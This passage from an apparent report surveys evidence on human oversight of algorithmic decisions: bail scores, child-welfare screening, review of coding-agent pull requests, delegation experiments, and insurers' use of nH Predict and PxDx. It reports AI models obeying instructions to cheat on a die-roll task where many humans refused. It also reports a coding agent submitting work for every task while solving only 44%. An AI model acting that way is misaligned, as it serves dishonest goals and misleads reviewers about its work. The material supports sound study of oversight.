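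A reviewer who ignores a tool can appear to follow it, because their decisions may often agree by chance. Suppose a tool recommends leniency in 80% of cases, and a judge who never opens it is lenient in 80% of hers. If her decisions are unrelated to the tool's recommendations, the two will still match 68% of the time.

### Staff who work around the score

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied the officers who produce the risk scores that bail judges see. She drew on 74 interviews across the United States and visits to eight jurisdictions. Most of the interviews were in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same tool. These officers interview defendants in jail, enter the risk factors and send the court a recommendation. They may override the recommendation, but must justify doing so to the court in writing.

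Many officers also told Riley about changes that aren't recorded as formal departures. Virginia's tool includes a question about whether the defendant has a job, which the training defines as at least 20 hours' work a week. One officer said he didn't care whether the person paid tax on the wages, because he thought the point of the question was whether they had a structured use of their time. A stricter colleague might have entered "unemployed" for the same person. Riley counts both formal departures and these changes as overrides, and finds that officers make them for moral, political and professional reasons. By her definition, the official override rate is too low by an unknown amount.

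People who never see the tool can also influence its results. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff avoided arranging interviews by reporting that defendants had declined them. Without an interview there is no score, and a public defender told Riley that the court may hold a note about non-cooperation against the defendant. In another state, where the tool needs no interview, the authorities told counties to fill in the software's fields however made most sense to them, so two identical defendants could get different scores without anyone overriding the tool.

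Interviews suit this subject because the people who fudge the inputs are often the only ones who know about it. But interviews can't show how common the practice is, and people tend to describe their own rule-bending as kindness. Riley's review of earlier research helps correct for this. It reports that judges' overrides more often favour white defendants, while overrides by child-welfare caseworkers may reduce racial disparities and improve accuracy.

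In the best-known child-welfare case, call screeners in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong.

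This is much better evidence of real review than an override rate, because it compares what the same staff did with good and bad scores. It is close to the test with planted errors that North would need. But it doesn't show that screeners catch every kind of mistake. They knew what the caller had said, and a score that conflicts with the caller's account is easier to doubt than one that is wrong for reasons nobody in the office can see.

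### When officials resist

Resisting the tool helped most when officials knew something relevant that it didn't and had time to use that knowledge. This fits the screeners in Allegheny County and the best 10% of bail judges. Polish counsellors also met people face to face, but most had four minutes or less, often in a shared office where people might not want to talk about their health.

Independence probably helps too. A judge doesn't need a supervisor's signature to overrule a score, and Polish counsellors knew that the ministry was watching. But the need to write a justification can't fully explain the difference, since Virginia's officers had to write one as well. In both places some staff expressed their disagreement through the answers they entered. If an agency makes overrides harder, it may get fewer of them and more answers chosen to produce a particular result, and a manager who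 sees only the falling override rate will think that staff have come to trust the tool.

Pruss also found that local custom affects whether judges use a tool. A judge may ignore one because nobody in her county uses it, and doing so doesn't require courage or any particular insight into the case.

The cases behind these conditions are few and come from different professions and countries, so they can't show how much each condition matters. They do make it unlikely that a single trait, such as obedience or distrust of machines, explains how officials behave.

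### Approving the work of AI agents

Software developers now face a version of Mr Holm's problem. A coding agent is an AI system that writes changes to a program with little supervision. It submits them as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code. A developer typically looks at the changed lines, approves them and merges them. If the changes cause trouble later, the team can revert them.

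Jarmak reports a test of four AI models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work for every task, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of them. A submission is therefore weak evidence that the change works, so somebody has to check it.

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, examined where responsibility for checking a coding agent's output is recorded. They studied 121 documents, including the manuals for four coding agents and the terms of service of seven companies. They didn't examine any repositories, so their study covers what the companies promise and what the software stores, but not what developers do. The terms make the user responsible for checking the agent's output, but Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation that records whether the user did so. An approval shows that someone with authority clicked "approve", but not what they read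 or understood.

Under the terms of one company, Cursor, the user is responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but the company's documentation describes a product that does the evaluating and records the result as an approval. A person sets a risk threshold once, and the software then approves changes below it without anyone looking. The user is therefore responsible for evaluating changes they may never see, whereas Mr Holm at least sees each file. Of the three other agents' makers, two require a human step before a merge and one only advises it.

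The preprint deserves some caution, since it's easy to miss something in 121 documents. Farrag and Saber originally made eight claims that something was absent, and readers who checked them refuted five.

Even before agents, human approval meant less than it appeared to. Farrag and Saber cite a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, in which 14% were about defects and 29% were about improving the code in other ways. But careful review seems to matter, since in three other software projects, components whose changes received little discussion had more defects after release.

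The volume of work to review has since grown. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported on 802 developers whose output of pull requests had reached 2.09 times its baseline, while the shares that teams merged and reverted stayed flat. This is somewhat reassuring, because alert reviewers would have merged a smaller share if the extra work had been mostly poor, and reverts should have risen if reviewers had let through many obvious faults.

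Flat merge rates, however, don't prove that people are still reviewing properly. A merge rate is an approval rate, so it has the same weakness as an override rate. Two teams could each receive 100 pull requests, ten of them faulty, and merge 90. If one team rejects eight faulty changes and two good ones, and the other rejects one faulty change and nine good ones, mostly over style, their merge rates are identical, but the first team has merged two faulty changes and the second has merged nine.

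A constant merge rate also doesn't show that each change gets as much attention as before. A team that spent five hours a week reviewing ten pull requests had 30 minutes for each. If it now receives 21 and still has five hours, it has about 14 minutes for each. The team could instead have found more hours, or the new changes could be smaller.

The revert rate is a better check because it depends on what happened after the approval. It still misses faults that nobody has noticed and faults that developers fix with a new change instead of reverting the old one. A flat rate also hides growth in the number of reverts that people have to deal with. If teams revert 2% of their changes, going from 1,000 changes to 2,090 raises the number of reverts from 20 to about 42.

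Many agents also ask for permission before individual steps, such as running a command or deleting a file. Users should approve nearly all of these requests if most are harmless, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of whether they are paying attention. The rate at which they refuse dangerous requests would be more useful.

A reviewer's rejection also has to stop the change. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where the agent can still make a change after the reviewer rejects it, from an effective gate, where the rejection blocks the change. A team can test which one it has by rejecting a harmless change and checking whether it goes out anyway.

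## Controlled experiments on review, delegation and blame

The North office couldn't tell from its override log whether its staff were catching errors, because nobody there knew which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment the researchers usually do know, because they choose what each participant sees. They can also randomly choose who gets a recommendation, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the recommendation and not to the kind of office that bought the tool. The drawback is that most experiments are short tasks that volunteers do for a few euros.

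### Can reviewers catch the system's errors?

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American high school pupils had ranked in a maths test. For each of 20 pupils, participants saw nine facts, such as the pupil's favourite subject and the family's socio-economic status. They could choose recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than 2 percentiles. In one group the recommendation automatically became the participant's answer, while in the other the participant could change it freely.

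Participants who couldn't change the recommendation chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them change it raised that share by 7 percentage points and their confidence in their answers from 41 to 48 out of 100. But their changes made the answers less accurate. Participants were less likely to change a recommendation with a large error than one with a small one, and when they did change a badly wrong recommendation, they tended to change it by less.

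The participants had little information to help them spot the model's errors, which may explain what looks like carelessness. The model used the same nine facts that they saw, so if it was wrong about a pupil, the same profile probably misled them too. They also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn where the model went wrong. The call screeners in Allegheny County, who were less likely to follow faulty scores, had heard what the caller said. Mr Holm is in the participants' position if he has only the form, and closer to the screeners' if he has time to telephone Ms Vega.

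Participants also followed the model more closely than they followed the other person, although the advice was almost identical. Sele and Chugunova call this automation bias, but nothing else on the screen contradicted the model, so the evidence for it is indirect.

The timing of the advice also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants and saw support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgement. Incorrect support affected their judgements, particularly when it came first. In the benefits office, headquarters has chosen to show Mr Holm a ticked box before he has read anything.

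### Professionals who knew that the tool discriminated

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested people who make similar decisions for a living. Its study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, began with 528 "applicants" in Italy and Germany. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, then decided how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models used neither characteristic.

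In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, on their own or with advice from one of the models. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

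The AI's advice still changed whom the professionals chose. On their own, they favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. For example, suppose that from 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, the professionals would pick the woman 530 times without an AI and 470 times with the generic AI. Sixty jobs would then go to men instead of women, although the professionals rejected the AI's choice hundreds of times. A manager who saw only the high override rate would conclude that they were deciding independently.

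The professionals knew that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, because the researchers had told everyone who used it. Money may be one reason the warning did so little. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, so the experiment rewarded them for performance and not for fairness. In later interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Training people to spot bias won't help much if their employer has already told them about it and pays them more when they ignore it.

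Gaudeul and colleagues also found that professionals who said they preferred men or Germans chose them more often, but to the same extent with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. The power to override therefore let existing prejudice through without making it worse. This is a milder result than their conclusion that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025), in the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

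Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people rely on AI selectively, when it supports what they already believe. In one pair of experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. This directly tested for automation bias, and the researchers found none, because participants followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert. The second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

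Automation bias looks less universal in these experiments than its reputation suggests. The Zurich students deferred to a model when they had no independent information. People who had contradicting evidence or preferences of their own departed from the advice much more readily, though this didn't necessarily improve their decisions.

### A randomised trial with a real judge

A field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, studied a judge, rather than volunteers, setting the terms on which arrestees could leave jail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe it as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. Court staff calculated scores for every case, using criminal history and age, but gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in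 an even digit. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

The first year produced 1,891 cases. The percentages below come from the counts that Imai and colleagues published. A signature bond lets someone go home on a promise to return, without paying.

| Result | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
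|---|---|---|
| Judge allowed a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Arrestee missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Arrestee committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Arrestee committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The printout made almost no difference to the judge's decisions on average. A trial of this size could miss a change of three or four percentage points, but it would have detected a change of ten.

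A judge might release as many people as before and still choose better whom to release, so Imai and colleagues look for that too. They sort arrestees into three groups. "Safe" people will stay out of trouble whether or not the judge detains them, "preventable" cases will offend only if released, and "risky" people will offend either way. A helpful score should lead the judge to detain more of the preventable group and fewer of the safe one. Nobody can see which group a particular person belongs to, but if the judge detains more of the preventable group, fewer people will offend. So the direction of the score's effect on that group has the same sign as

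(rate of offending without the printout) − (rate of offending with it)

This holds only if the printout affects arrestees' behaviour solely through the judge's decision, and if detaining people never makes them more likely to offend. The difference is 28.0 − 27.3 = 0.7 points for new crimes, which suggests slightly better choices, and 5.2 − 6.3 = −1.1 points for violent crimes, which suggests slightly worse ones. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

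An average effect near zero can combine opposite effects that cancel out. The share of women who got a signature bond rose from 79% without the printout to 84% with it, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues find suggestive evidence that the scores made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men the tool rated as risky. However, the data were preliminary, and these gaps could easily have arisen by chance.

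The result seems hard to reconcile with Kentucky's, where a recommendation changed many bail decisions. Kentucky's recommendation arrived as a state policy for every judge, whereas the Wisconsin judge got a printout in half the cases and could ignore it. Under Albright's liability theory, a state policy should protect judges from blame more than a printout the court was still testing. Three-quarters of Wisconsin arrestees were also already released on a signature, so there was less room for decisions to become more lenient. The judge might also have learned from the even-numbered cases which facts the tool counted and used that knowledge in the odd-numbered ones, which would shrink the measured effect. Imai and colleagues checked whether one case influenced another and report evidence that this didn't happen.

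The Dane County trial also differs from the ICE case because it compared having a tool with not having one, whereas ICE headquarters removed "release" from a tool that supervisors had used for years. The trial did not vary the tool's settings, so it can't show whether a judge who barely reacts to a new printout would react more to a change in a tool that the whole courthouse relies on, or not react at all.

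### Does setting a goal for a machine make misconduct easier?

Besides the reviewers, someone at headquarters has to tell the system what to do, and how they give the instruction may affect what they are willing to ask for.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of cheating. A participant sees ten rolls of a die and reports each result, earning one cent for each 1 reported, two cents for each 2 and so on. An honest person can expect about 35 cents, and someone who reports ten sixes gets 60. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

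| How the participant reported or gave instructions | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll in person | Every report matches the roll | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls | All six numbers match | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example data to train the machine | The set in which reports match rolls | About 50% |
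| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The dial is fully at "accuracy" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted the low honesty in the last two groups. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say how the machine should make the money, whereas someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has put a lie in writing. They hadn't predicted the fall from 95% to 75%. Apparently some people who wouldn't have lied about a roll themselves will write a dishonest rule for a machine to follow later.

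The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have had a 14% chance of looking honest. A participant who chose at random among the three sets of example data would have had a 33% chance. Köbis and colleagues partly address this by comparing the numbers that people or their machines reported, instead of sorting participants into categories, and their main findings held. The order of the four groups is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them. Even if many participants gave the dial little thought, that is still a problem, because a vague control lets people choose a dishonest outcome without thinking about it.

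In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues expected more of them to delegate when they could use the dial or the example data, but about half did so with each method. Honesty among those who delegated was much the same as in the first study. People who had the dial behaved worse, but there is no sign that they sought it out to hide behind it, so the results fit the idea that they drifted into dishonesty better than the idea that they planned it.

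Headquarters could instruct its own system in similar ways. A points table resembles the explicit rules. To refuse people whose recent work was a failed attempt, somebody has to type "25" next to "recent work", and a colleague can ask why. If headquarters asks a supplier for a model that cuts spending by 5%, nobody has to type anything about trial weeks, and the model may single out those claimants anyway. Köbis and colleagues cite a real case of this kind, in which a rent-setting algorithm marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" fixed prices unlawfully.

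The comparison is limited because participants kept the money they gained by cheating, while an official who sets a threshold may gain nothing personally and may sincerely believe that spending is too high. Choosing a stricter threshold also isn't dishonest in itself. But in both cases, someone who writes explicit rules has to see what they are asking for, while someone who sets a dial doesn't have to.

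### Agents who refuse

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. They didn't ask the AI model for significantly more cheating than the human. The writers described about 25% of the instructions as dishonest, while independent raters judged 40% to be dishonest, so the writers may have judged themselves too leniently.

The researchers recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them to follow their instructions, but about half refused when told to cheat fully. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) overwhelmingly obeyed the same instruction. Newer models have since replaced these four, so the result describes how systems of that period behaved. The most effective guardrail was a strongly worded ban on the specific form of cheating, added to the user's instructions. It is also the hardest to use widely,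 because someone has to foresee each kind of misconduct and write a ban for it.

An agency that replaces officials with software loses human refusals like these. If headquarters orders five hundred caseworkers to apply a rule that breaks the statute, some may object or quietly decline, but a points table applies the rule to every claim. The same independence let Boston housing staff get around a rule meant to integrate the projects, and an agency that replaces its officials loses that kind of resistance too.

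*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that handing decisions to a machine can make people behave better. In its experiment, players risk losing their money unless the group contributes enough to a common fund. The incentives probably explain much of the difference from the die-roll experiments, since a die-roller gains alone by lying, while a player in the group game loses along with everyone else if the fund falls short. People were also using agents to avoid doing something unpleasant themselves before software was available for this. The same article describes an experiment without machines by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who could choose someone to share out money for them tended to pick whoever would give away the least.

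### Who gets blamed?

Mr Holm's decision whether to override a recommendation depends partly on the blame he expects. Most experiments on blame use games in which players can pay to punish one another, or vignettes, short invented cases that participants read and judge.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let one player choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or delegate the choice to a second player. If the second player chose the unfair division, the people who lost out mostly punished that player and largely spared the one who had delegated. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found that decision-makers could escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person, even though a machine can't lose money as punishment.

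In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants vignettes in which a car under the shared control of two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver drove and the other could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

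People who delegated to a machine were treated leniently in one experiment, while the person who shared control with a machine took most of the blame in another. The experiments differ in whether that person could still intervene. The delegator in the game had no further part in the decision after handing it over, whereas the human driver was in the car and could have prevented the death. In the benefits office, headquarters is in the delegator's position and Mr Holm is in the driver's. If both results carry over, he will get more of the blame and headquarters less, as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would suggest.

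How people judged the caseworker would depend a lot on what they knew. Participants in the car experiment read that the human had made a mistake. Someone who reads that "a caseworker reviewed the claim and failed to notice the trial week" will probably see a mistake too. They might judge him differently if they also read that he had two minutes to review the claim and that the form had no field for the trial week.

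In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to imagine that a patient was suing a radiologist for missing a serious abnormality on a scan. More of them sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them judge a radiologist who had disagreed with it less harshly.

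This is some support for the imbalance that Niu described without measuring it, in which people blame an official more for wrongly overriding a system than for wrongly following it. But a radiologist whose AI had also missed the abnormality fared little better than one who had no AI at all, so following the machine wasn't much of an excuse. The override rule can take account of this by adding F, the blame for wrongly following a recommendation. An official then overrules when p exceeds

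(L + f) / (B + L + F)

In the strictest of the invented offices, setting F at half of L lowers the bar from 90% to 64%. Mock jurors' responses can't establish the true values, but they suggest that F is above zero and below L, at least for missed diagnoses. The jurors didn't consider the opposite error, in which a doctor follows a false alarm and a patient has needless treatment. If that error rarely leads to a lawsuit, doctors have good reason to agree with a tool whenever it reports a problem.

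### What a short task leaves out

The stakes in most of these experiments were small. A die-roller could expect to gain at most about 25 cents by cheating, and the professionals in the Commission's study earned around five euros. The die-roll task is still useful, because it predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transport. But an official who wrongly overrules a tool may face a disciplinary hearing, and a claimant who gets the wrong decision may lose her flat. Higher stakes could make reviewers more careful or more afraid to disagree with the tool, and experiments with five-euro rewards can't show which.

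Reviewers in the laboratory also don't have time to get used to a tool. The Zurich students judged 20 pupils and the professionals 12 pairs of applicants, while Mr Holm opens forty files every working day. After a year he might know which kinds of claim the tool gets wrong, or he might have stopped checking because it is usually right. The professionals in the Commission's study wanted to hear whether their decisions had turned out well, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the tool. Sele and Chugunova say that the balance between acceptance and accuracy depends on how reliable the tool is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether the reviewer can see and understand the information behind the recommendation.

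The participants had no supervisor who might refuse to countersign and no colleagues to tell them that nobody in the county uses the score. They also couldn't get a different recommendation by entering "unemployed" instead of "employed". In real offices these things affect decisions, perhaps more than any bias that psychologists can measure in a half-hour experiment.

The participants also couldn't get the tool changed, because the researchers controlled its settings and kept them fixed to make the comparison fair. The experiments therefore leave out what happened at ICE, where headquarters rewrote the scores to match the supervisors' overrides. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that research on AI in government should take seriously both cognitive biases and the organisational and institutional problems that come with them.

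An agency could run that research on its own staff with little equipment. The clerks in Wisconsin ran their trial with a printer and the last digit of a case number. The agency could require a countersignature for overrides in half its offices, chosen at random, and compare how many planted errors the caseworkers correct in each half. It could test the ticked box, or the order in which the score and the file appear, in the same way.

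## Inquiries, lawsuits and press investigations

Inquiries, lawsuits and press investigations, unlike experiments, deal with decisions that have caused people to lose their savings, care or freedom. They can also uncover internal targets and memos that few organisations would give a researcher. But an allegation, a leaked document and a judge's finding deserve different amounts of trust, and one news story may contain all three.

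### A forecast of 16.6 days

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. She was insured through a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to Medicare, the US government's scheme for older people. A program called nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. According to her medical notes, she couldn't dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that it should have paid for over three weeks of her care. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public scheme for people with little money.

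Ross and Herman (2023) described how the program worked in *Finalist*, a series of four articles for the health news site STAT. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million earlier patients, then produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. NaviHealth, which made the program, also managed nursing-home care for Ms Walter's insurer, Security Health Plan. NaviHealth told the reporters that it doesn't use the program to make coverage decisions. But two days before the denial, one of its medical directors cited the 16.6 days when asserting that Ms Walter no longer qualified for care. Security Health Plan declined to discuss her case, citing privacy law.

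UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in May 2020, after Ms Walter's denial, and was never her insurer. Her case shows that a doctor could use the forecast as a reason for a denial, but not how UnitedHealth later ran the company. A more relevant case is that of Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member who broke her leg in the summer of 2020. Her doctor told her to keep off it for at least six weeks. The program predicted a stay of 15 days, and the insurer stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date. She stayed for nearly three months and was billed almost $40,000, which a judge later ordered the insurer to pay in full.

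### Who could approve care and who could deny it

UnitedHealth says physicians make every denial. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, deal with patients and nursing homes and may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, reviews the patient's records and decides. The company says these doctors don't rely on nH Predict. It accepts that coordinators use the tool to help set review dates for each stay, but says the schedule depends on their clinical judgement.

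The medical director signs denials, but the coordinator has much of the practical control, because a case never reaches the doctor if the coordinator approves more days. Someone who wanted more denials could make it harder for coordinators to approve days, without influencing the doctors at all.

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, NaviHealth set coordinators a target in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days that the program projected. In 2023 it lowered the figure to less than 1%. The target applied to patients' combined days. If the program allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay for 101. If one of them then caught pneumonia and needed five extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of four days early, or two days early under the 3% target.

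The target may have tightened less than it appears, because the 2023 version counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document didn't mention them. A patient who leaves after two of ten projected days frees eight days for other patients.

NaviHealth replied that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures. It said supervisors didn't apply the target to individual patients or judge employees by it alone. Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing it. One of them, Amber Lynch, lost her job in 2023 after missing her performance goals, including this target, but she had also missed paperwork deadlines.

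The disagreement over whether the target applied to individuals matters because a single coordinator could easily miss it by chance. In an invented example, suppose the program's forecasts are right on average and the typical stay is 17 days, but actual stays vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of eight days. A coordinator with 30 patients a month would miss the 1% target about 45% of the time through bad luck alone. Across tens of thousands of patients, these variations would largely average out, and missing the target would mean that the forecasts were too short or that staff were keeping patients too long. The presentation that Ross and Herman saw included a monthly breakdown of case managers' results against the target, which fits the former employees' account better than the company's.

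There is less evidence that the doctors failed to review the cases they received. In 2021 coordinators complained that a doctor kept overturning their recommendations for continued care, including for patients who still needed antibiotics through a drip. A supervisor told them that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager told the reporters that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its doctors to read every document in a file. One supervisor's remark about one doctor doesn't show what the others did. Records of how long each doctor spent on each file would be much more useful.

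### A rule about who may approve

NaviHealth also limited which requests for admission to rehabilitation its front-line staff could approve. Its written rules required them to send certain requests straight to a doctor, including most of those from permanent nursing-home residents, some people with dementia, and people with wounds. A current and a former employee said the doctors almost always denied the nursing-home residents' requests. The company rejected that description, saying these cases were complex enough to need a doctor and that it didn't know its denial rates.

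On 8 November 2023, NaviHealth managers told staff to stop following the rules and use more discretion. One employee recalled thinking, "You tied our hands so tight," before "all of sudden" getting the freedom to approve. NaviHealth said that an internal review had found nurses and therapists could handle more cases, and that the change was unrelated to federal scrutiny.

This was a configuration change much like the ones at ICE, since Medicare's coverage rules and the doctors' authority stayed the same that day. Comparing approvals before and after that date would show how much the routing had mattered, as long as the comparison ended before new federal regulations took effect in January 2024.

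Patients could appeal a decision to stop paying, but winning might not help them for long. A former coordinator said her supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals and lost the third within days. He went home with a fever, and the next day an ambulance took him to hospital, where he spent three weeks with bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth declined to discuss him without a privacy waiver. It said there can be good reasons for repeated denials, for example if a ramp that the patient needed before going home has since been installed.

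### What the Senate report and the lawsuit have established

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three insurers, according to RISE's *Medicare Advantage prior authorization investigation*. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorisation (approval before care begins) rose every year while the company was automating the process, according to Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024). A federal court later summarised the Senate report as confirming that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

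The increase is consistent with the employees' accounts but doesn't show that the tool caused it. UnitedHealthcare gave the work to a new contractor in 2019, then bought that contractor and standardised its training, and any of these changes could have raised denials. The figures Axios describes also cover permission to begin care, while the 1% target applied to how long patients stayed afterwards.

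Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. A judge dismissed most of their claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims depend on the company's insurance documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the human review they had been promised. On this theory, a member who got every day of care she needed could still have a claim if she didn't get that review.

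The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected, and whether the tool was designed to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, but it does not have to produce the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the program. The families may therefore learn a lot about the motives for the settings but be unable to check the settings themselves.

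The court expressly deferred the question of whether the company used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. At a September hearing, a magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 1 September 2026). Under the timetable set in May, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), but the September hearing may have pushed that date back. As of October 2026, no court has found that UnitedHealth replaced its doctors with an algorithm. If the families prove that it did, the statement that physicians decide would be agency laundering that attributes the decisions to a doctor instead of, as is usual, to a tool.

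The complaint also claims that more than 90% of appealed nH Predict denials are reversed, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Few patients appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases. If 10 of 1,000 people appeal and nine win, at least nine denials were wrong, but the other 990 could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

The main evidence about Cigna, another large insurer, is how little time its doctors spent on each claim they denied. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that the doctors could reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, whom the reporters named, denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would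 have taken her about 20 hours at that average speed.

In the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," describing a procedure that took ten seconds for fifty claims.

These timings are much stronger evidence than the four-minute interviews in Polish job centres, because a counsellor could have learned something in four minutes. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' approval added nothing to the system's selection of claims. If state law requires a doctor to review the file, approving the selection without reading the file may itself be a violation.

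The timings don't show how many denials were wrong. Cigna says it uses the technology, called PxDx, to verify the codes on common, low-cost procedures, and that the check comes after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Some claims carry the wrong code and might be denied even if someone opened the file. But a patient whose claim is denied still gets the bill. The Hospitalist describes a California lawsuit in which members allege that the system often denied payment for care they had needed.

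ProPublica later reported that a U.S. House committee had asked Cigna for its documents. The committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of prior authorisation, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Those figures can't serve as an error rate for PxDx because they come from a different process, as she acknowledged by asking whether they were "at all illustrative" of the company's other business.

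Cigna's doctors probably had the formal power to open any file, but they had no reason to, since the system presented the claims in batches and the company accepted the result. The reporters described both the system and the doctor who signed, and they named her as well as the company.

### Paying suppliers from the savings

In January 2026, the US government began a related six-year pilot, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), in traditional Medicare in six states. Private technology companies use software, including AI, to help review requests for treatments that the government considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's criteria.

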